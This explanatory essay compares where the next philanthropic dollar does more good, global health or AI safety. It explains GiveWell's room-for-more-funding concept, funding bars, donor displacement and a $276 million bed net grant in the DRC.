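# Room for More Funding in Global Health and in Talent-Constrained AI Safety

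## The two fields and the question of the next dollar

Global health and AI safety draw on some of the same philanthropic donors. Donors in this debate use "global health" to mean preventing disease and early death among poor people, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. AI safety means research, policy work and training that aim to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, either through misuse or because its developers lose control of it. A donor who wants to do as much good as possible with a fixed sum has to ask which field would make better use of the next dollar. The answer depends partly on how much each problem matters, and partly on how much extra money each field can turn into useful work and how quickly.

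### What money buys in each field

A health delivery program brings a product or service whose effect researchers have already measured to people who lack it. Childhood vaccines, vitamin A and malaria medicine reach people this way, but bed nets are the standard example. The mosquitoes that carry malaria bite mostly at night, so a net treated with insecticide keeps them off people who are sleeping and kills many of the mosquitoes that land on it. A campaign buys nets in bulk, counts the people in each household, hands out nets accordingly and replaces them a few years later, when they have worn out.

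In August 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026), a philanthropic funder in San Francisco, announced a $276 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed net campaigns. The grant, the funder's largest for work of this kind, is for about 90 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029. Nearly every household in the country should get nets at least once, and five of the areas with the most malaria should get a second round if the national malaria program agrees. Without the grant, 10 of the country's 26 provinces would have entered the campaign cycle with no funding. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches health programs and recommends grants to them, contributed $64 million of the total. It estimates that the nets will avert roughly 67,000 deaths, most of them among children under five. That works out to about $3 per net and $4,100 per death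 averted, not counting any spending by governments and other funders on the same campaigns.

AI safety has little to buy in bulk, so its grants pay mostly for people (researchers, engineers, policy analysts, the staff of training programs) and computing time for experiments on AI models. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that one new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in a first year, enough to pay dozens or hundreds of people to work full-time. Some of the money renews grants to organizations that have done well, and some goes to applicants. A growing share goes to projects that do not yet exist, for which the funder must first find a founder. Muehlhauser's examples include a credible scorecard of AI companies, better tools for monitoring the reasoning a model writes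 out before it answers, and more specialized outside auditors.

Readers who replied to Muehlhauser mentioned several established AI safety organizations, including METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Nobody has a firm count of the field's workforce. One reader extrapolated from earlier estimates that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving answered that the true number was probably higher, because the earlier estimates undercounted staff at AI companies and missed some academics.

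What the money buys affects how fast each field can grow. A net campaign that doubles its budget can order twice as many nets and repeat in a new province what it did in the last one, though it too needs staff and government partners. A research organization that doubles its budget has to find people who can do the research. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) states that direct delivery of health programs scales more readily than advocacy or scientific research. The remark concerned the funder's own health and wellbeing grants, but AI safety consists largely of research and advocacy, so the same difference plausibly exists between the two fields.

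### Average value and marginal value

A program's average value is the good it has done divided by the dollars it has spent. Its marginal value is the good that the next dollar would do. The two can differ greatly because sensible managers do the most productive work first.

Suppose that a program's first million dollars averts 300 deaths, its second 200 and its third 100, for an average of 200 per million. If a fourth million would avert only 50, the marginal value is a quarter of the average. Now suppose that another program averts 150 deaths with every million, including the fourth. The next million would avert three times as many deaths in the second program, but a donor who compared averages would choose the first.

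The Congolese grant is an example. Its $4,100 per death averted is an average over the whole grant, and the true figure presumably varies between a first round of nets in a province with moderate malaria and a second round in one of the worst-hit areas. The average also isn't an estimate for the next dollar. The grant now covers campaigns in all 26 provinces until 2029, so further money for nets must go to another country or to a denser campaign in the same one, and either could avert fewer deaths per dollar.

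AI safety has a similar problem. The best-known research groups may have done excellent work with their first few million dollars, but that record is a poor guide to the value of the next few million if they cannot find more staff of the same quality. Conversely, a field with few past results could use more money well if capable people were waiting for funding.

### One funder with a stake in both

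Coefficient Giving faces this choice every year because it funds both kinds of work. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started in 2011. Good Ventures worked closely with GiveWell from early on, and their partnership grew into a separate organization, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to an Associated Press report on KSL (2026), it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes.

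In December 2025 GiveWell reported that Coefficient Giving had set aside $175 million for its recommendations in 2026. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised the figure to $1 billion, nearly doubling the total it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade. It called the increase a "one-off surge" and not a new normal level. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), the organization committed $418 million in grants in 2025. It had passed $400 million by mid-2026, and its total for the year might approach or exceed $1 billion. Its research staff had grown from 38 to 79 in two years.

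On the AI side, Muehlhauser wrote in spring 2026 that Coefficient Giving expected to make around $1 billion in AI grants that year from Good Ventures' money. Dozens of other AI safety funders it advises would add to that.

The similar billion-dollar figures for the two fields don't show whether the next dollar does equal good in each. The global health figure is a commitment to a single adviser's recommendations, and Coefficient Giving makes many other health grants on top of it. The AI figure was a forecast of a year's grants. It is also very large relative to the field's workforce. Divided equally among 1,400 people, it would give each about $700,000, and many of them are paid by companies or governments. Even if the true workforce is twice as big, spending at this rate has to go largely to new people, new organizations or bigger computing bills.

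Within its health and wellbeing portfolio, Coefficient Giving tries to equalize the value of an additional dollar across grants. If a dollar would do more good through GiveWell than through its other health grants, it can do more good with the same budget by moving money to GiveWell. This is partly why it sent so much of the 2026 increase to GiveWell, while also lowering its funding bar, the minimum value per dollar at which it will make a grant. It offered no such comparison between health and AI, saying only that it was also expanding its AI work rapidly.

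### The Anthropic money

Coefficient Giving sped up mainly because it expected much more money to arrive soon, from Good Ventures and from others. It tied that expectation to the value of "extremely volatile assets". The most prominent such asset in late 2026 is stock in Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It priced 980 million of them at $83 each, which raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Fortune, 2026). Almost none of that cash is for charity. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* (2026), the company sold 956.35 million of the shares, and existing shareholders sold the other 23.65 million, worth about $2 billion. The charitable money is in shares that the founders, the employees and a company fund still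 hold.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company's filing with the US securities regulator describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The company has also put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of its stock, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It matches shares pledged by employees, giving three for each one pledged by longer-serving staff. The founders' pledges, the fund and the employee program together amount to roughly 20% of the company, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* (2026).

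| Source of money | Approximate size | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's allocation to GiveWell's recommendations | $1 billion | Committed for 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving's AI grants from Good Ventures | $1 billion | Expected during 2026 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion at $83 a share | Shares contributed; no timetable for giving |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and company match | $66 billion at $83 a share | Press estimate; most shares not yet free to move |
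| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not binding; recipients undecided |

Restrictions on sale will hold back most of the employees' and founders' money for some time. The Associated Press reported that many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027. According to Mint, however, employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. For sales beyond that, they must fix the number, price and date well in advance. The founders must wait up to a year from the date of the prospectus, although they may transfer up to 29% of their holdings from about the six-month mark, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* (2026). Even a completed gift may not reach a working charity quickly, because many donors give shares to a donor-advised fund,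 an account that provides an immediate tax deduction but is not required to pay anything out in a given year.

The sums also change with Anthropic's share price. The stock closed at $81.91 on November 24, its fourth day of trading, below the listing price, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* (2026). Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the founders' pledges by about $1.35 billion, more than Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitment to GiveWell. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna have moved their stake into a nonprofit, so some of the established money in both fields may rise and fall with the new money.

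These shares are not reserved for either field. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic suggested that its fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and it gave the effects of AI on workers as an example of a problem to address. It ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which would exclude some AI policy work. Separately from the fund, the company recently pledged $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area.

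Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) treats future money for health as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that owners give away in the near term, and the share of those gifts that goes to health and wellbeing. Because the numbers are multiplied, errors in them compound. If owners give away 20% of $100 billion in assets and 20% of those gifts go to health, health programs receive $4 billion. If all three numbers are half as large, they receive $500 million. The same reasoning applies to AI safety, with its share of the gifts as the third number. Coefficient Giving thinks future funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be low or zero, and it is spending early so that organizations can grow before the money comes. It also asks whether global health will have enough fundable plans and enough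 leaders ready to carry them out. A shortage of people is therefore a concern in both fields, though a greater one in AI safety.

### What the comparison leaves open

Even with good measures of each field's capacity, the comparison lacks a common unit. Researchers can measure a health program's effect on deaths. For example, Coefficient Giving, on GiveWell's advice, funded a grant to deliver the antibiotic azithromycin to infants in Burkina Faso, and a large randomized trial found that mass treatment with the drug cut child mortality by roughly 14%. No trial can count the AI catastrophes that a grant prevented, so the value of AI safety spending has to be estimated from how likely such a catastrophe is, how much a given project lowers the odds, and how much weight a donor puts on people who would live long after it. Informed people disagree about each of these by large factors.

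Views about AI also affect health giving. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures generally expect that transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could make people everywhere much richer and reduce the need for health giving later. That is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner, but it does not determine how large the budget should be.

So a donor has to judge how much one kind of good is worth relative to the other. If the marginal value of health giving stays constant, someone who believes the next dollar does ten times as much good in AI safety as in global health should keep giving to AI safety until its marginal value has fallen by 90%. If the ratio is 1.1, a fall of about 9% is enough to reverse the choice.

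## What room for more funding means

To compare marginal values, a donor needs to know how fast they fall as a program grows. Donors in global health usually discuss this as "room for more funding". The idea dates from GiveWell's 2009 blog post *An essential question that no one is asking charities*, which argues that donors should ask whether extra money would produce more of a charity's main program, as well as whether there is good evidence for that program.

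GiveWell found some impressive charities where more donations would not pay for more of the work that made them impressive. Smile Train raised money to pay doctors in poor countries to treat cleft lips and palates, but GiveWell concluded that it had "more money than doctors" and spent over half its funds on other activities, such as research and grants to other organizations. The Aravind Eye Care System restored people's sight very cheaply, but fees from paying patients covered its free surgery, so donations went to different work, such as handing out spectacles and free food.

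Earmarking a gift does not solve the problem. GiveWell's *“Room for more funding” continued* (2009), a follow-up post the next day, pointed out that restricting a gift to Smile Train's surgery does nothing about the shortage of doctors. The charity can spend the gift on surgery and move the same amount of its unrestricted money to something else.

GiveWell asked charities for a scenario analysis, a description of what they would do at several levels of income. In late 2009, VillageReach, which worked on vaccination in Mozambique, supplied one showing room for several million dollars over six years. According to GiveWell, by early 2011 VillageReach had met its short-term need and had room for about $1.4 million more over the next several years.

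### The definition

In 2009 GiveWell was asking about room for more funding but had no formula for it. GiveWell (2021) defined its room for more funding as the sum of the giving opportunities it had found that met or exceeded a stated funding bar.

The same idea fits in one line of algebra. Let m(x) be the marginal value of a program once it has x dollars. Let x₀ be the money that the program already expects from all sources, and b the bar. If marginal value falls as spending rises, then room for more funding is

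R(b) = x₁ − x₀, where m(x₁) = b.

Room for more funding is the extra spending that brings the value of the next dollar down to the bar, b. If the next dollar is already worth less than b, the program has no room.

R has no definite value until someone states b. The EA Forum is a discussion site for people interested in effective giving, and its reference entry *Room for more funding* calls it "a matter of definition" how steeply returns must fall before an organization has no room left. Two evaluators who agree on every fact about a charity can therefore report different amounts of room if they choose different values of b.

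Real programs seldom have a sharp point at which they are fully funded, although the phrase also suggests one. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) distinguishes a funding-gap model, which has a threshold, from a returns function, which gives the impact at every level of funding. A companion post, *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017), argues that returns often fall less steeply than the idea of a gap suggests. Where returns fall slowly, a dollar just beyond the bar does almost as much good as a dollar just before it, and a small change in the bar greatly changes the amount of room.

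### The benchmark and what "6x" means

GiveWell expresses its bar as a multiple of a benchmark, which GiveWell (2026) describes as the value per dollar of giving cash to people in poverty in low-income countries. The benchmark counts only the increase in recipients' consumption and leaves out any effect on health, deaths or the local economy. The calculation starts from a person who consumes $2.15 a day, in dollars adjusted for local prices. Doubling that person's consumption for a year is one unit of value. A dollar at the benchmark produces about 0.003 units, so one unit costs roughly $330. A program at 6x does six times as much good per dollar, so one unit costs about $56.

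Comparing a death averted with a rise in income requires a value judgment, which GiveWell calls a moral weight. GiveWell (2025) values saving a life at about 100 times as much as doubling one person's income for a year, with some variation by age. At that weight, a program that only averted deaths would reach 6x at about $5,600 per death averted and 8x at about $4,200. GiveWell's models also include other benefits, such as higher income later in life, and GiveWell warns readers not to take the estimates literally.

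Moral weights affect room as much as the bar does. A donor who values income gains more than GiveWell does will find that more income programs clear a given bar. GiveWell has apparently made some allowance for this. In November 2025 its general bar was 8x, but it applied a 6x bar to programs that raise incomes, according to GiveWell's *GiveDirectly*, which explains a grant for pilots of new kinds of cash transfer.

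GiveWell used to call its multiples "times cash" because it took the benchmark from the main program of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to poor households. New research then led GiveWell to estimate that the program was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. In November 2025, GiveWell separated the benchmark from the charity instead of rescaling every other estimate, so GiveDirectly's main program is now rated 3x to 4x rather than 1x.

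Multiples from different funders aren't interchangeable. At Coefficient Giving, a bar of 1,000x means each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient Giving estimates this is roughly 4.5x in GiveWell's units, but the conversion depends heavily on judgment. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), staff of the two organizations assessed a sample of each other's grants in 2025. Their frameworks differed by a factor of about three on the sample from Coefficient Giving, which makes many riskier policy and research grants. Coefficient Giving weighted both sides' views equally and settled on an adjustment of 1.6.

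### A worked example

Suppose a malaria charity has raised enough to continue its present work. It has plans for another $70 million: $10 million for the worst-hit districts at 12x, $20 million for districts with less malaria at 7x, and $40 million for towns where the disease is rarer at 4x. These numbers are invented. Because value falls in steps here, the charity's room for more funding is the total cost of the planned work at or above the bar.

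| Funding bar | Work that clears the bar | Room for more funding | Average value of that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x | Worst-hit districts | $10 million | 12x |
| 6x | Worst-hit districts and districts with less malaria | $30 million | 8.7x |
| 3x | All three | $70 million | 6x |

The charity's plans are the same in every row, but its room for more funding is seven times as large at the lowest bar as at the highest. At a bar of 6x, the funded work averages 8.7x, but the last dollar buys work at 7x and the next would buy work at 4x.

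### Budget gaps, absorptive capacity and unmet need

Charities and journalists often quote other amounts that sound like room for more funding. One is the budget gap, which is the difference between what a charity would like to spend and what it expects to receive. A charity can have a large budget gap and no room for more funding if the extra money would pay for work below the bar.

GiveDirectly was in this position in 2021. It could have used far more money and was still a GiveWell top charity, but GiveWell at the time estimated its program at 1x and had a bar of 8x. GiveWell held back about $110 million that year for later grants rather than give it to GiveDirectly. It defended the delay by calculating that even if the value of giving opportunities fell by 10% every year, an opportunity at 5x would take about 15 years to fall to 1x. GiveWell thought the true rate of decline was much lower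 after accounting for investment returns on the money it held back.

Absorptive capacity is how much a program can spend in a given period, regardless of how cost-effective the spending is. Suppose a vaccination charity has $20 million of work at 10x, but hiring and training the teams to do it will take until next year. Under a 6x bar, the charity has $20 million of room, but its absorptive capacity this year is close to zero. A donor could pledge the money now and pay it when the teams are ready.

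Funders face the same limit. When Coefficient Giving made its original, smaller commitment to GiveWell for 2026, it expected that operational constraints would prevent GiveWell from spending all of it that year, although it thought the grants were worth making. An estimate of room for more funding should therefore state the period it covers. GiveWell, for example, asks its top charities about their needs over the next three years.

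Unmet need is the harm that remains, whether or not anyone has a way to reduce it. More than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, and GiveWell estimates that about seven in eight of those deaths would not occur if child mortality were as low as in rich countries. This need becomes room for more funding only where someone has a program that can prevent some of the deaths at a cost that clears the bar. GiveWell's researchers have recently begun to look at access to medical oxygen, for example. Where children die for lack of oxygen and no organization is ready to supply it, a donor can fund only the work of designing a program.

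The gap between need and room for more funding can be even wider after a disaster. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, GiveWell found dire needs, but many of the worst obstacles were logistical, and it thought that having too many nonprofits involved might be making matters worse. It could not tell whether the relief effort had room for more funding. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, it concluded that the relief effort had no room because the government could pay for the best possible response.

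GiveWell's definition covers only opportunities it has found, so its reported room also depends on how much it searches. It had 17 researchers in 2019 and 22 in late 2021, and it expected its room for more funding to grow from about $200 million in 2020 to $450 million in 2021. Part of that growth came from also accepting programs about as good as its existing top charities, after previously looking for better ones. GiveWell thought its limited research capacity, more than a lack of good programs, was the main obstacle to finding more.

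### How GiveWell sets its bar

GiveWell sets its bar at the level where it expects to be able to fund everything it finds above that level, not by a principle about how much good a dollar ought to do. If F is the money GiveWell expects to have, it chooses b so that R(b) = F. With $10 million for the invented malaria charity, it could fund only the work at 12x. With $30 million it could go down to 7x, and with $70 million to 4x. More money lowers the bar, as it did in 2026, when GiveWell went from 8x to 6x.

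This makes statements about GiveWell's total room partly circular. If GiveWell moves its bar until room equals money, a report that it has "room for a billion dollars" may show only that it expects a billion dollars. Before 2021, GiveWell did not clearly track how much room it had found above a given bar, and it treated the money it had directed in a year as its room for that year. It is more useful to know how much room there is above each of several bars, such as 8x, 6x and 3x.

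In practice, the bar adjusts to the available money with a delay, because GiveWell must forecast both its income and the results of unfinished research. In 2021 it expected to have $560 million but to find only $450 million of good opportunities. It allowed up to $100 million for grants between 5x and 8x and saved the surplus rather than lowering the bar until the money ran out, because it expected to find better uses soon. In July 2022, GiveWell (2022) reported that it no longer expected to have enough money for all the cost-effective opportunities it would find, although six months earlier it had had more than it could spend above its bar.

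Longer forecasts are even less reliable. In 2021 GiveWell projected that in 2025 it would have $960 million available and would identify $1.5 billion in funding needs. It committed $418 million in 2025, less than half of either sum.

### One estimate for a whole grant

To apply this definition, an evaluator must know how value changes as spending rises, but published cost-effectiveness models often give a single figure for a program in a particular place, whatever the size of the grant. Some readers of GiveWell's work have objected that this hides diminishing returns. In the worked example, the full $70 million plan averages exactly 6x, so a funder with a 6x bar who saw only the average would approve all of it, including $40 million of work at 4x.

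GiveWell replied to one such reader that most of its opportunities are separate gaps with fixed boundaries, such as a vaccination program in one Nigerian state. It acknowledged that it had not explicitly modeled diminishing returns within a gap, because it usually has to decide whether to support the program at all. Returns do diminish from one gap to the next. If GiveWell looks at net campaigns in six states and four clear the bar, it funds those four, and their average cost-effectiveness is above the bar.

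An older GiveWell workbook fits this account, since one of its sheets lists the size and estimated cost-effectiveness of each top charity's funding gaps. The reply is convincing when the gaps are small and conditions within each are similar. It is weaker for a grant that covers many provinces, unless the evaluator estimates each province separately. In either case, a donor to GiveWell's general grants fund should expect the next dollar to do about as much good as the bar implies, not as much as the average grant.

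### Displacement

So far x₀, the money that a program already expects, has been a fixed number, but it can change because donors respond to each other's gifts. If one donor's gift leads another to give less to the same charity, the charity gains less than the first donor gave. This is displacement, which GiveWell's staff call "funging", from "fungible".

GiveWell's December 2014 post *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who each want to fill a charity's entire funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to pay, she best serves her own values by keeping her money for something else. Bob has the same reason to wait for Alice, so each gains by hiding their plans. GiveWell's preferred solution was for both to be honest and each pay half.

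Displaced money still does some good somewhere. If a share d of a gift is displaced, the gift's value per dollar is

(1 − d) × (value at the charity) + d × (value of the other donor's next-best use).

Suppose a charity's work is worth 12x, and another donor would spend any money displaced by a gift to the charity on work worth 6x. The gift is worth 12x if it displaces none of the other donor's money, 9x if it displaces half its own amount, and 6x if it displaces its full amount.

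The 2014 post describes a real case in which a gift displaced half its value in other donations. A donor privately told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor wanted it to have up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift toward its target, it would have steered $1 million of other money away from SCI, which would still have ended up with $6.3 million. If it had ignored the gift, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these two totals, at $6.8 million.

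The same problem arose on a larger scale with Good Ventures, which could have filled the funding gaps of all GiveWell's top charities by itself. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) considers three policies. Good Ventures could wait until individuals had given and then fill the remaining gaps, which would fully fund the charities, but each individual gift would then save Good Ventures money. It could match individual gifts dollar for dollar, which would encourage individuals to give but let their choices determine how much each charity received. Or it could commit to a fair share in advance and stick to it.

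GiveWell chose the fair share, recommending that Good Ventures pay for either all of the most important gaps, which came to $24.9 million, or half of a longer list of gaps suitable for individual donors, whichever was greater. The second was greater, at about $44.4 million. GiveWell accepted that this could leave good work unfunded in the short run because it feared that full funding would cost the charities tens of millions of dollars in donations from individuals, and perhaps much more as the number of donors grew.

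In a critical blog post, *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Benjamin Ross Hoffman objected that Good Ventures was so much richer than the other donors that its fair share was probably above 80%. He also thought the policy gave donors a false impression that money for the top charities was scarce. In a longer essay, *GiveWell*, he argued that Good Ventures should fund the top charities completely if they were a better use of its money than any alternative, and give them nothing if they were worse. Other donors would then move to their next-best option, which was probably also good, since they had shown similar judgment in choosing the first.

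Hoffman's argument depends on what displaced donors do next. If they give the same amount to a charity nearly as good, little is lost. If they give less or lose the habit of giving, GiveWell's caution makes more sense. Some donors may not respond to displacement at all. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2016), the economist S. Nageeb Ali noted that many people give partly for the "warm glow" of contributing personally, which a large funder's plans don't necessarily take away.

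Paying a fixed share of a charity's funding gap does not prevent displacement over several years. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016), by the philanthropy blogger Carl Shulman, explains that gaps can carry over from one year to the next. If small donors give more this year, the charity starts next year with a smaller gap, and a funder that pays half of the gap then pays less. GiveWell had seen the effect of carried-over money with the Against Malaria Foundation, which received more than it could use at first. By 2013, GiveWell judged the charity's room for more funding to be limited.

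In 2016, Good Ventures dropped the fixed share and began to base its giving to top charities on its overall budget and priorities rather than the size of their funding gaps. Displacement is still possible, because Coefficient Giving now tries to keep its funding bar level with GiveWell's. When other donors give GiveWell more, GiveWell can fund more of its list, so its next opportunity is weaker and Coefficient Giving has less reason to add money. The reverse happened in 2025, when Coefficient Giving found GiveWell's next opportunities more attractive than it had expected. It named as a minor reason that GiveWell had raised $307 million from other donors in 2024, against a median forecast of $421 million.

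## How much health delivery programs can absorb

Many health delivery programs can grow for a while without losing much of their value per dollar, because the next district needs the same product and procedure as the last one. Growth is still limited by conditions in the countries where the programs work and by the number of researchers available to investigate the next grant.

### Why a delivery program can grow

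Malaria Consortium, a nonprofit that works with African governments, is distributing more than 16 million nets in three Nigerian states and the capital territory. allAfrica's *Making Every Net Count* describes how community health workers go door to door, register each household, hand over its nets and track the distribution on a digital platform. Managers can see almost immediately where deliveries are stuck or workers have missed an area. Coefficient Giving funded the program on GiveWell's recommendation with a grant of $62 million, or just under $4 per net.

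To add another state, Malaria Consortium would order more nets, recruit and train more local health workers, and repeat the procedure. It would still have to choose the right net, since many mosquitoes now resist pyrethroids, the traditional insecticides, and newer nets combine a pyrethroid with a second chemical. It could also check the results, because survey teams visit households before the campaign, just after it, and one, two and three years later to see who still has a net and uses it.

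In seasonal malaria chemoprevention, health workers give young children preventive medicine during the months when malaria spreads most. According to GiveWell, Malaria Consortium distributed over 100 million courses to more than 22.5 million children in 2025, an average of between four and five courses per child.

A program can grow this way only if money covers every step. In December 2024, GiveWell made a grant for 4.4 million nets for Ituri, a province in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In August 2025, it recommended another $9.6 million, or about $2.20 per net, to deliver them. Timing also matters, since nets take months to order and ship. Earlier Congolese campaigns ran late because the government lacked the money to plan a full cycle at the start. A large early grant can therefore increase how much a country can spend well.

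### From an extra dollar to a child under a net

GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) lists the main parts of a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. About $180 million buys some 80 million nets for all 26 provinces. Another $35 million pays for the Against Malaria Foundation to manage distribution in about eight of them, and $9 million pays for 124 surveys of coverage. The remaining $54 million or so goes toward 12 million nets for second campaigns in the worst-hit provinces.

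The grant works out to $3 for each of its 92 million nets, but GiveWell thinks that only 46 million of them are additional, meaning that nobody would have distributed them without the grant. Each additional net therefore costs about $6. The number of additional nets is lower mainly because some of the grant's nets replace nets that the Global Fund would have bought. The Global Fund is an international body that pools money from governments and private donors to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. GiveWell expects that, without the grant, the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets in the Congo. With the grant, GiveWell expects it to spend about the same amount on delivery alone. GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analysis counts only the additional nets, so its estimate of about $4,100 per death averted should already account for the replaced nets.

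GiveWell estimates that roughly 16 provinces would have gone without a campaign between 2027 and 2029. Coefficient Giving counted 10 provinces with no funding at all. The two figures may be compatible, since a province can have some funding but not enough for a campaign.

A delivered net protects a child only if the child sleeps under it. GiveWell expects about 8% of nets to go missing before delivery. After a campaign, about 87% of Congolese children under five sleep under a net, compared with about 25% without the campaign, so the campaign protects about 62 more of every 100 children.

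GiveWell estimates that malaria would kill 8.8 of every 1,000 children under five each year in the areas the grant covers if they had no nets. A year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the place. Protecting 1,000 children for a year therefore averts between two and five deaths.

These estimates draw on trials in several countries, but GiveWell also looked for an effect in the Congo itself. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* uses a household survey from 2023 and 2024 to compare families on either side of provincial borders. Provinces hold their campaigns at different times, so families on one side may have new nets while those on the other have old ones. Children had fewer malaria infections and a lower risk of death where nets had arrived recently. This finding supports the earlier estimates, though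 no journal had yet reviewed it. GiveWell hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and was still reviewing that work when it published the finding.

### Where the next dollar buys less

The value of a net depends heavily on how much malaria there is. GiveWell rates the Congolese grant at 16x its benchmark, well above its 6x bar. The table below uses GiveWell's estimates of malaria deaths in other places to show what the same grant would be worth there if nothing else changed.

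| Place | Malaria deaths per 1,000 children under five each year | Value if only this rate differed |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of the Congo in the 2026 grant | 8.8 | 16x |
| Nigerian states in another recent grant | 7.3 | 13x |
| Chad | 4.7 | 8.5x |
| Zambia | 2.5 | 4.5x |

The last column is a simple calculation, not GiveWell's rating of these countries, which also differ in prices, mosquitoes and other funders' plans. It shows how a program that works equally well everywhere can fall below a 6x bar as it expands.

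Malaria rates also vary within a country. In the Congolese survey, 5% of children tested in Kinshasa had malaria, as did 9% in Nord Kivu, where some high-altitude areas have very little of the disease. The rate was above 50% in several other provinces. The grant leaves out half of Nord Kivu and over a third of Kinshasa. However, as GiveWell grew more confident about the number of malaria deaths, it added provinces whose estimated value is closer to its bar, so parts of the grant are worth less than 16x.

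Once every province has nets, a funder can pay for more frequent campaigns. Nets in the Congo stay in good condition for only about 18 months, but campaigns usually come 30 to 40 months apart. More than 80% of infants sleep under a net just after a campaign, but only about 50% do after two years and 20% after three. A second round after two years reaches many children whose nets have worn out, but some of the new nets go to children who still have a usable one. GiveWell is paying for extra rounds in at most five provinces, where malaria kills enough people to justify this overlap.

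GiveWell thinks insecurity will probably force the cancellation of one or two campaigns, as happened recently in Nord Kivu and Sud Kivu. Poor transport, the risk of fraud and frequent changes of campaign managers also make campaigns harder to run. The national malaria program would have to coordinate 31 campaigns in three years, up from 21 in the previous funding cycle. SANRU, which runs most net campaigns in the country, would probably deliver most of them. GiveWell worries that the extra work could lower the quality of the campaigns or of other malaria work. The Against Malaria Foundation knows how to buy nets and work with distributors, but it has not yet managed a distribution by itself. GiveWell will therefore release the money for the second rounds only if the Global Fund, the national program and SANRU agree to the plan.

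The Global Fund gives no country more than 10% of its malaria money, which is one reason for the gap in the Congo. In the previous cycle, the fund paid for 49% of the net campaigns there and GiveWell paid for 36%. GiveWell's share will now be about two thirds. GiveWell acknowledges that other funders could respond by giving less, in this cycle or a later one. When it tested its estimate under different assumptions, the middle half of the results ran from 5.4x to 20.8x. The grant is probably worth making, but it could turn out slightly below the bar.

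Other programs face different limits. Seasonal malaria medicine has reached millions of children in West Africa, but GiveWell has been cautious about expanding it in eastern and southern Africa because resistance to one of the drugs is widespread there and the existing trials have limitations. GiveWell has supported the program in parts of Uganda and Mozambique, and is helping to fund a randomized trial in Malawi that could justify a larger expansion. Until the results arrive, the value of extra funding for that region will remain uncertain.

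Malaria vaccine programs have difficulty bringing children back for later doses. *Gavi Secures $214m to Reverse Malaria Vaccine Funding Cuts* (Addeh, 2026) reports an analysis of African countries that have used the vaccine for at least a year. In the areas that offer it, 80% of eligible children received a first dose and 70% a third. Children need four doses, so to fully protect the rest, a program must find families that health workers have already missed at least once.

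### GiveWell's grants since 2021

In 2021 GiveWell expected a surplus of funding, but by July 2022 it forecast a shortage. A donor who had decided in 2021 that global health had no room for more funding would have had to reverse that judgment within about a year. GiveWell now says it may raise its bar when it expects less money. Its general bar in November 2025 was 8x, higher than the 5x it had accepted for some grants in 2021.

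GiveWell raised $616 million and directed $427 million in 2025, according to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). (The $427 million includes donations to particular charities, so it is a little higher than the $418 million in grants that GiveWell usually quotes.) The difference between the amounts raised and directed is not necessarily a surplus, because GiveWell tries to start each year with enough money for all the grants it plans to make that year. It began 2025 with $413 million available, so much of what it raised that year was for grants in 2026.

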